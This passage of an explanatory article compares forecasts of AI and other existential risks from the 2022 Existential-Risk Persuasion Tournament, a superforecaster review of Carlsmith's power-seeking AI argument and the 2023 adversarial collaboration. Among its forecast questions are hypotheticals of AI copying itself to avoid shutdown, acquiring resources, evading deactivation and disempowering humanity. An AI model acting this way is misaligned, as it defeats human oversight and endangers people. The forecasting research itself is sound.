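| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About 0.004% | About 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The groups' forecasts differed by many more percentage points on AI than on nuclear weapons. But the ratio between their extinction forecasts was nearly the same for both risks, so whatever kept the groups from agreeing was probably not specific to AI.

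They also disagreed about biology. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at only 0.01%. Matt Clancy's report *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, treats the XPT's forecasts of biological catastrophe as the best available but notes that the two groups disagreed substantially. Its conclusions depend heavily on which group's forecasts are used. One biology expert who took part recalled failing to persuade the superforecasters that new techniques had made mass killing easier, partly because the tournament's rules restricted the sharing of dangerous information. The experts may therefore have had evidence they could not share.

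The groups were closer on how to allocate resources. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share before and after the tournament. Asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons in their final answers. They apparently thought AI was more neglected than nuclear war but less likely to cause a catastrophe.

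### How far the medians moved

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the opening and closing medians for extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts began at 6% and ended at 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. These are the gaps on the three scales used earlier for the invented pair, with KL divergence again calculated from the more worried side:

| Measure of the gap | First forecasts: 6% and 0.5% | Final forecasts: 3% and 0.38% |
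|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Log-odds | 2.54 | 2.09 |
| KL divergence | 0.096 | 0.036 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed on every scale, by about half in percentage points but by less than a fifth in log-odds. It narrowed because the experts became less worried. The superforecasters also became less worried, which moved them away from the experts and, in log-odds, offset more than a third of the narrowing that the experts' shift alone would have produced. If the experts' arguments had any effect on the typical superforecaster, something else outweighed it.

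It is not clear why the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters may have persuaded them, or they may have lowered their estimates in the second stage, when they were still talking only to other experts. The medians from the start and end of the tournament don't show which happened. Karger mentioned the news as another possible cause, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time. The change was statistically significant in a test that assumed the forecasts were independent, but people who have spent months reading each other's arguments don't give independent forecasts. There was also no comparison group of experts who forecast on the same dates without debating.

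Dropouts make the results even harder to interpret. Only 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, according to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the organisers' paper. That means 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. If AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of the 32 remained, and a few departures can shift the median of such a small group. Karger thought that those who left would not have changed their minds much, which is plausible but hard to verify.

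There was even less movement elsewhere. Karger saw some convergence on extinction from all causes and on AI extinction by 2050, but little on several other long-run risks, and judged that persuasion had been "largely a wash". On the shorter-run questions, too few people gave early forecasts for the organisers to measure convergence properly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other.

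The medians also hide large differences between individuals. One participant estimated a 22% chance of extinction from AI during the tournament and later raised that estimate. Another recalled a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Exchanging forecasts was unlikely to reconcile these two views.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants' own accounts offer fair evidence of fatigue. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that the persuasion stages dragged on for nearly three months, although most of the useful discussion was over within a couple of weeks. The organisers had asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 questions, but McCluskey would have preferred a few central ones, such as when AI not aligned with human aims would become dangerous. Another participant noted that superforecasters and experts met only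 after months of work, when nobody was obliged to post on the forum. In one team, only about a third of the members joined the discussion. Some forecasters carelessly gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers' summary of the results. This is evidence against fatigue as the main cause, because the people who kept arguing should then have moved the most. It isn't conclusive, since someone who posts for four months may have been unusually sure of their views to begin with. The 2023 study of 22 people is a better check, because they argued only about AI and in more depth. Their disagreement also persisted.

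The format may have done more harm than the length. Participants typed comments to one another at different times, without a moderator to work out where they disagreed. One participant could remember many conversations in which both people changed their views, but none in a comment thread. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent and compared others to two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

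Participants also lost their anonymity after the first stage. *Deep Analysis* quotes the organisers conceding that this "may have been a mistake", since people find it hard to abandon a public position. RAND had thought the same when it designed Delphi. Anonymity might well have brought the medians closer, though perhaps through conformity rather than learning, as on some Delphi panels. The order of the stages probably mattered too. Participants spent weeks in a team of their own kind before meeting their opponents, so anyone inclined to conform could conform to allies. One participant suspected that these team identities had made people stubborn.

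#### Too little knowledge of machine learning

Only 32 of the 169 participants were AI experts, so few people could settle a technical argument. McCluskey found that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and could not get them to look closely enough to see why this time might be different. McCluskey reported only one success, with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which made the problem seem solvable. A sceptical participant, by contrast, complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial grasp of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious critics.

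Both complaints may be justified, but the forecasts suggest that better technical knowledge would have closed only part of the gap. The two groups were not very far apart on what AI would be able to do. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The groups disagreed much more about the effects of such abilities. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, compared with 2% to 3% among superforecasters.

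Another set of answers gives a rough idea of how much the timing of AI mattered. Asked to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%. In log-odds, this closes a little more than half of the gap with the experts' 3%, which is consistent with McCluskey's guess that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. But the experts' 3% already allowed for the possibility that such AI never arrives, and they would presumably have raised their estimate too under the same assumption. Different views on timing therefore probably explain less than half of the disagreement.

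#### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Experts drawn from elsewhere might have started with lower estimates of the risk from AI. Karger accepted criticism of the choice of experts as very good, and would have preferred to sample them from a well-defined group.

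There was also selection among the superforecasters. Three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks. The initial gap might have been wider if they had participated.

Selection explains the groups' initial forecasts better than it explains why they stayed apart. It would account for the lasting gap only if loyalty to the movement kept the experts from changing their forecasts. But the AI experts' median fell by half, while the median of the superforecasters, who had much weaker ties to the movement, fell by only about a quarter.

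#### Rewards, and forecasts that nobody will check

Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation for the participants' failure to change their views. On this account, participants looked for evidence that supported them, as people ordinarily do, and took less care when they were less likely to be embarrassed by the result. Their failure to change their views would be more puzzling if they had been patiently weighing faint clues about the distant future. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when they could soon be proved wrong.

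That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI's abilities to grow slowly and then rise suddenly will forecast little out of the ordinary in 2024 but extraordinary change by 2080. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris, that near the start of a curve it is hard to tell whether it will stay flat or rise sharply. The short-run results do not much favor either side, since experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament.

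The rewards were weak. A participant could understand the opposing group perfectly and earn the full bonus for predicting its answers without changing their own headline estimate. Weak rewards gave participants less reason to change their estimates, but they don't explain why people who had read a good argument for another number would prefer to keep their own.

#### Percentages and anchors

The organisers also asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When they asked the same people again, this time giving examples of rare events with known odds, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents seem to have picked the lowest number offered, whatever it was. Karger had not repeated the test on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities but may show the same effect.

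Participants in the tournament may also have anchored on earlier estimates. The background material on AI listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%. The participant who gave 22% suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, the best-known high estimate, as the limit of respectable opinion.

Anchoring is a good reason to doubt the level of the forecasts. It does less to explain the gap between the two groups, because both had the same background material and a shared anchor should pull people together. Participants were also able to express small probabilities. Both groups put the chance of natural extinction at about 0.004%, which they could base on what is known about asteroid impacts.

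#### Trust in base rates

That agreement on natural extinction is perhaps the most informative result in the tournament. The groups gave the same answer when they had a long record from which to take a base rate (how often an event happened in the past), but without a record they had to decide how much an argument should count. Karger described an exchange in which an expert cited Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Such a reply doesn't dispute any step in Ord's reasoning, so an expert can add little to answer it.

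This account fits the pattern across risks better than fatigue or recruitment does. It also matches the different starting points that Rosenberg and colleagues found a year later among AI sceptics and concerned participants. But it does not fully explain why people who gave a high probability to one kind of disaster tended to give high probabilities to the others, even where the evidence had little in common. They may have had a general sense of how fragile the world is, or simply been pessimists. Some may have thought the risks were connected, for example because better AI would make biological weapons easier to build. Karger did not think the data could distinguish between these possibilities.

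### The review of Carlsmith's argument

One way to find out where people part company is to divide the argument into steps. Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had done this in a report on whether AI systems that seek power threaten humanity's survival. The report gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 with the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose superforecasters reviewed the report and supplied their own numbers. These are the results from May 2023:

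| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% | 5% |
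| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first half of Carlsmith's argument more convincing than he did, and the second half far less so. Multiplying their probabilities for the first three premises gives 42%, compared with his 21%. For the last three, the results are 0.5% and 25%, a fiftyfold difference. As in the XPT, the two sides disagreed less about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what would happen afterwards. The superforecasters accepted that such systems would probably be hard to align, but thought that people would almost always contain the damage.

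The superforecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2%, while the bottom row gives 1%. A group's figures for separate steps need not multiply to its figure for the whole, because people who give high answers to one step may also give high answers to the next. Even so, the fivefold difference is a reason not to read much into the exact size of the gap between 1% and 5%.

Carlsmith moved a little towards the reviewers' view. Carlsmith explained that the arguments in their written reviews had not been very persuasive, and that it was unclear how much weight to give their numbers alone on questions so far beyond their track record. Carlsmith had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower.

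The last of these reasons is sound in principle. If someone expects a panel of sceptics to answer 1% and they do, that person has learned nothing new and has no rational reason to change their forecast. The same could be true of many experts in the XPT, who must have known before they joined that plenty of capable people doubted the danger from AI. But this holds only if they had judged the extent of that doubt correctly, which reciprocal scoring happened to test. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. For them, at least, the real figures should have been a surprise and a reason to lower their own.

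## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to argue only about AI, to see whether closer engagement than in the 2022 tournament would make a difference. It used an adversarial collaboration, a format that goes back to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Kahneman, in the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, recalled first trying it about 40 years earlier with his wife, Anne Treisman. Most of the many experiments they designed on a visual effect succeeded, but they still disagreed about the role of attention in it. The general problem, he said, is that "people don't change their minds." Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scientists who had finished such projects and found that they rarely gave up their original theory, though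 many came to understand the problem better.

No experiment can test whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so participants in the 2023 collaboration looked for cruxes, mainly events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

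### Eight weeks of argument

All 11 sceptics had taken part in the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers picked sceptics who had given good reasons for their forecasts and worked well with others. To find the 11 concerned participants, they began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records.

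The organisers paid participants by the hour and asked for three to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The sceptics therefore spent far more time on the case for concern than the concerned participants spent on the case against it.

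Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange turned hostile.

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four more, some of which were fuller versions of the quick ones. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen, since the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely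 the event was, must average to the participant's present forecast.

### Who moved, and why

The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about 20% measured in percentage points, 27% in KL divergence (calculated from the concerned side), and only about 8% in log-odds (from 5.81 to 5.34). Under the definition used for the other processes, this counts as narrowing on all three scales, but the concerned participants' median was still more than 100 times the sceptics'.

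Even this modest change depends heavily on one person. The median of the 11 concerned participants is the sixth-highest forecast, and the same participant held that place at the start and at the end. This participant went from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. If that forecast had not changed, the concerned median would have stayed at 25%. By the participant's own account, then, the median fell because of recent events, not the sceptics' arguments.

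Five other concerned participants also lowered their forecasts, and none raised them.

| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on AI taking over without killing everyone |
| 60% | 30% | Greater public awareness, which made a slowdown of AI research more likely |
| 25% | 20% | Unexpectedly serious reactions to the risk |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Evidence that modern humans were less deadly to other human species than assumed |
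| 21% | 18% | Likely regulation in the United States and the European Union |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

The six forecasts fell by a total of 55 percentage points, and the three participants who cited policy responses account for 38 of those points. Only the participant who started at 65% gave the project's discussions as a reason. This person now put 10% on an AI takeover that leaves some humans alive, which the study doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. The lower forecast therefore reflects a change in the kind of disaster this person expected more than a drop in concern.

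Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a period in which AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior to them. Another raised their forecast after noticing that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count. They then lowered it after working out how many people would have to die for the economy to shrink as much as the definition required.

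A third sceptic, who had started at one in 100 million, noticed an inconsistency during a call. They saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. They rightly inferred that their forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten. They eventually settled on one in a million, a hundredfold increase that barely changed the gap in percentage points.

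The participants were chosen for their extreme views, so some drift towards the middle was to be expected, even though the organisers had taken fresh forecasts at the start. The two highest forecasts in each camp fell, and the lowest genuine forecast among the sceptics rose. The changes were small and there was no comparison group, so the news and ordinary drift could together account for all the narrowing.

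### What would change one person's mind

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated their value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. The formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

D is the KL divergence between the new forecast p and the old forecast q:

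D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms here are to base 10. In the study's example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If the AI does this, her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%.

| | It happens | It doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
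| Alice's probability | 35% | 65% |
| Her new forecast of catastrophe | 28% | 15.7% |
| Divergence from her old forecast of 20% | 0.0080 | 0.0027 |
| Probability × divergence | 0.0028 | 0.0017 |

The two products add up to a VOI of 0.0045. For comparison, the most Alice could learn is whether AI will cause a catastrophe. There is a 20% chance that the answer is yes, which would improve her logarithmic score by 0.70, and an 80% chance that it is no, which would improve it by 0.097. Her average gain would be 0.217. The crux is therefore worth 2.08% as much as knowing the answer, close to the figure for the better cruxes in the concerned group.

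VOI is higher for events that are both informative and reasonably likely. The sceptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but they put the chance of this at only about 0.2%, so its VOI was low. VOI is also small in absolute terms for anyone who is nearly certain. Its maximum is 0.0034 for someone with a forecast of 0.1%, compared with 0.24 for someone at 25%, so the camps are better compared by VOI as a share of each person's maximum.

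Many events that people often argue about turned out to have no value of information (VOI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study's data, includes the example of Eve, a sceptic who at that point put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. Eve put the chance of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15% but would have stayed at 3% on catastrophe whether or not they happened, so the question had a VOI of zero for Eve. Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median member of each camp, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

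Part of the trouble was how questions were worded. Both camps cared whether AI systems would seek resources and try to preserve themselves as a step towards other goals, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. But a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of it didn't help them. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another complained that the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

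The median value of a participant's own best question was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned participants and 9.5% for the sceptics, so the typical participant expected to keep more than 90% of their uncertainty even after learning its answer.

### What would bring two people together

Two people can learn a great deal from how a crux resolves and still disagree as much as before, so Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), for pairs of people. It measures disagreement as the sum of the KL divergences between two forecasts in both directions, which equals the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. VOD is the pair's present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once the crux is settled. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if it is negative.

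The two people may disagree about how likely the crux is, so the study uses compromise odds, calculated by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. If Alice gives a crux 99% and Bob gives it 1%, their odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, and the compromise is even odds, or 50%.

The best convergent crux concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. These are the forecasts of a typical pair, a concerned participant with the alias Yael and a sceptic with the alias Blake:

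| | Now | If testers find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael gave the event a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, for a compromise of 22.2%. With those weights, the pair's disagreement should fall by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a drop in the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. But the 5.35% strictly applies to their logarithmic measure, and averaging the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7.

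Blake's view hardly changes in either case. The testers will probably find nothing, which will make Yael less worried and narrow the gap between the two. If the testers do find the abilities, the gap will grow.

The result also depends on whose probability one uses for the crux. With Yael's probability, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible future forecasts average out to the present one, while with Blake's it falls to 20.9. The apparent convergence therefore mostly reflects Blake's belief that events will go against Yael's expectations. A bet between them on what the testers will find would reflect much the same disagreement.

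The table below gives the medians for some of the strongest cruxes. The last column refers to the typical pair for each question, so it can't be calculated from the medians beside it.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Probability: concerned, sceptics | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens: concerned, sceptics | Expected effect on a pair's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | Narrows by 5.4% |
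| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.2% | Narrows by 2.1% |
| The computing needed for a leading AI result falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 0.3% | Narrows by 1.4% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43%, 2% | 26%, 0.5% | Widens by 5.3% |
| At least four of 12 proposed US policies on AI are in force | 65%, 15% | 20%, 0.1% | Widens by 7.1% |
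| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | Widens by 10.3% |

The crux expected to widen disagreement most was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15%, while Claire, a sceptic at one in a billion, would not move, so the gap between them would halve. If they didn't, Riley would rise to 33.8%. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%. The calculation uses a compromise probability below 5%, so the expected gap between them grows.

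The proposed policies have a similar effect. Every concerned participant would be less worried if the United States adopted them, but the sceptics think adoption is unlikely, so the compromise probability is lower than the concerned participants' own. Rapid economic growth is a better example of an event that participants interpreted differently. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

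The result for a typical pair can also differ from the results for other pairs. The study had 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and the question about dangerous abilities was the best convergent crux for 49 of them. When Riley is paired with another sceptic, Flint, answering the question would remove 23% of their disagreement, again mainly because Riley gave the event a 55% chance and Flint gave it 1%. For a few pairs, the answer would increase the disagreement. Some concerned participants said they would worry less if testers found the abilities, since this would show that the tests worked and might prompt governments to act.

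### Whom each side would believe

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, each camp's most valuable one was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. This question was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median sceptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. For the concerned camp, it was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which was worth 2.43% to them and nothing to the median sceptic. The sceptics' second-best question also relied on superforecasters, who would judge whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely to exist by 2100.

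This could happen without tribal loyalty, because when a colleague whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too, while someone whose reasoning you think is faulty may just have made another mistake. One sceptic said that alignment researchers seemed to think so differently that a change in their views would matter only if the reasons for it were good. Rosenberg and colleagues also think that participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, though their data cannot rule out plain deference.

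Neither side completely distrusted the other. The concerned participants gave at least some weight to superforecasters. One sceptic raised their forecast partly because they had learned more about how people who had helped to develop AI, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, saw the risk. Another doubled a forecast at one point simply because most other participants' forecasts were higher, but still finished below their starting figure.

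This pattern matters for any panel that hopes to persuade outsiders. Most of these sceptics would learn very little from a statement signed only by alignment researchers, however many signed it. A few superforecasters who publicly raised their estimates might influence them more.

### Four explanations of the disagreement

After the 2022 tournament, some critics suggested that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. The 2023 study is fairly good evidence against this. Its participants spent far longer on AI, spoke face to face and could summarise the other camp's case. The sceptics did most of this work and still hardly changed their forecasts, so it is unlikely that their forecasts were low because they didn't know the case for concern.

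The test was weaker for the concerned camp, whose median member spent less than half as long on the project as the median sceptic. Some participants thought the other side still misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

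The camps disagreed, sometimes widely, about what would happen with AI in the next few years. The concerned participants gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems by 2030, while the sceptics gave 10%. But settling most such questions would not bring their long-term forecasts much closer, and the best single crux removes only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement. Several cruxes together might remove more. The organisers did not ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once, so we don't know how much the effects overlap.

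Any search for cruxes is also limited in what it can find. If two people knew of a likely event that would settle their argument, and agreed on how likely it was, their forecasts would already be fairly close. The search was still useful because it showed that sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while concerned participants already found the theory persuasive. If testers found the dangerous abilities, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold to 1%, which is a large step in log-odds but still far below the concerned median.

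#### Different clocks

Longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both camps thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

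The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Even if AI could do almost all mental work, many important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots could take much longer to develop than software, and AI might run short of useful training data. Societies might decide against using powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, while the concerned participants gave 4%.

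At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader group of severe outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and people's average rating of their lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.34 |
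| Any of the severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 1.88 |
| Any of the severe outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.44 |

Over 1,000 years the two camps come surprisingly close. The sceptics spread the risk over the centuries, with 12% for 2100 to 2200 and 20% for the years from then until 3023. The concerned participants gave those periods only 3% and 1%, because they expected the danger to come before 2100. (These are separate medians, so they need not add up to the totals.)

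Measured in log-odds, most of the narrowing between the forecasts comes from also counting less extreme disasters, and the longer period accounts for the rest. Measured in percentage points, the broader definition widens the gap, and the longer period accounts for all the narrowing. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over 1,000 years, so the similarity of 30% and 40% is little evidence about the true risk. It does undermine the idea that the sceptics thought AI was safe. One of them considered even a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

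The two groups also disagreed about what goals AI would have. The concerned participants thought that a wide range of goals would give an advanced system some reason to remove people, because they might interfere or because it wanted the resources they use. The sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no reason to think them especially likely. Some argued that deception and violence have disadvantages for whoever uses them, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

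#### Which claim is extraordinary?

The last explanation is that the camps had different views of the world that were not mainly about AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within 77 years, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent.

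One concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that the camps multiplied probabilities differently. The sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list had five independent steps, and everyone gave every step a 50% chance, all five steps would have about a 3% chance of happening together. Using the sceptics' list would then give a 3% risk of extinction, and using the other list would give 97%. Nearly all of that gap would come from the choice of which outcome needs explaining, and the estimate for each step would still look reasonable.

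This explanation fits the participants' comments well, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the difference in timing. That evidence comes mainly from the comments themselves, and the study did not test whether the same people would also split over multi-step arguments on another subject. The 2022 tournament gives the explanation some support, since people who worried about one kind of disaster tended to worry about the others. An explanation this general is also hard to refute, because it can account for anything the more specific ones leave unexplained.

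### Objections to the study

With only 11 people in each camp, a few different recruits could have changed the ranking of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing 11 people at random from each camp, allowing repeats. The concerned camp's best cruxes stayed near the top. The sceptics' ranking was mostly noise, although the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the draws. The finding that people trust their own side therefore looks more reliable than most of the rest of the list.

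The organisers also chose the sceptics for their scepticism, so the group cannot represent superforecasters in general. This selection matters less for a study of why people disagree than it would for an estimate of the risk. The sceptics could have raised their forecasts by several percentage points if 80 hours of study had revealed a flaw in their reasoning, but none of them did.

The funder's role in recruiting the concerned participants is harder to dismiss. People whom Open Philanthropy's staff recommended as good advocates for concern may have been unusually committed to it. However, their starting forecasts ranged from 4% to 65%, which suggests that their views differed. Recruitment on the concerned side also cannot explain why the sceptics kept their views.

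The definition of existential catastrophe was extremely strict. Short of extinction, it required the world economy to stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This favours low forecasts from anyone who thinks killing nearly everybody is difficult, which was one of the sceptics' main arguments. But the camps' forecasts of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity still differed about thirtyfold, so the definition can't be the main source of the disagreement.

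A more serious problem is that all the results on cruxes depend on people predicting their own reactions. When participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters of increasing size, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe, assuming both disasters happened, was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the same event went from raising their forecast to lowering it. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

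The project also produced a small, accidental test of such predictions. The concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their views little, but three of them lowered their forecasts within two months because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. If people misjudge so soon what will change their minds, the 5% that the best crux is supposed to remove could be much too low or much too high when the crux resolves.

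## Joint papers by opponents, 2023 to 2026

The 22 people who argued about AI in 2023 could only predict what would change their minds. In other sciences, opponents have run a test together and signed one paper about the result. Two recent papers of this kind, one on happiness and one on consciousness, ended very differently, and the contrast helps explain what opponents in the AI debate have been able to sign.

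### Money and happiness

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond $200,000. Killingsworth and Kahneman, without Deaton, then looked together for an explanation for the difference, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. The three published their joint answer in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023).

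Before they started, Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that both studies were sound and were meant to measure the same thing, and that Killingsworth had measured it better. Kahneman and Deaton had used a survey of yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Killingsworth had prompted 33,391 employed adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. The two also agreed that the levelling off found in 2010 was robust, so it should appear somewhere in Killingsworth's data.

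They guessed that happiness levels off only among an unhappy minority, and they could check this with data they already had. They expected the change at about $100,000, after allowing for inflation and different income brackets. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income below and above that figure.

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
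|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (very unhappy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
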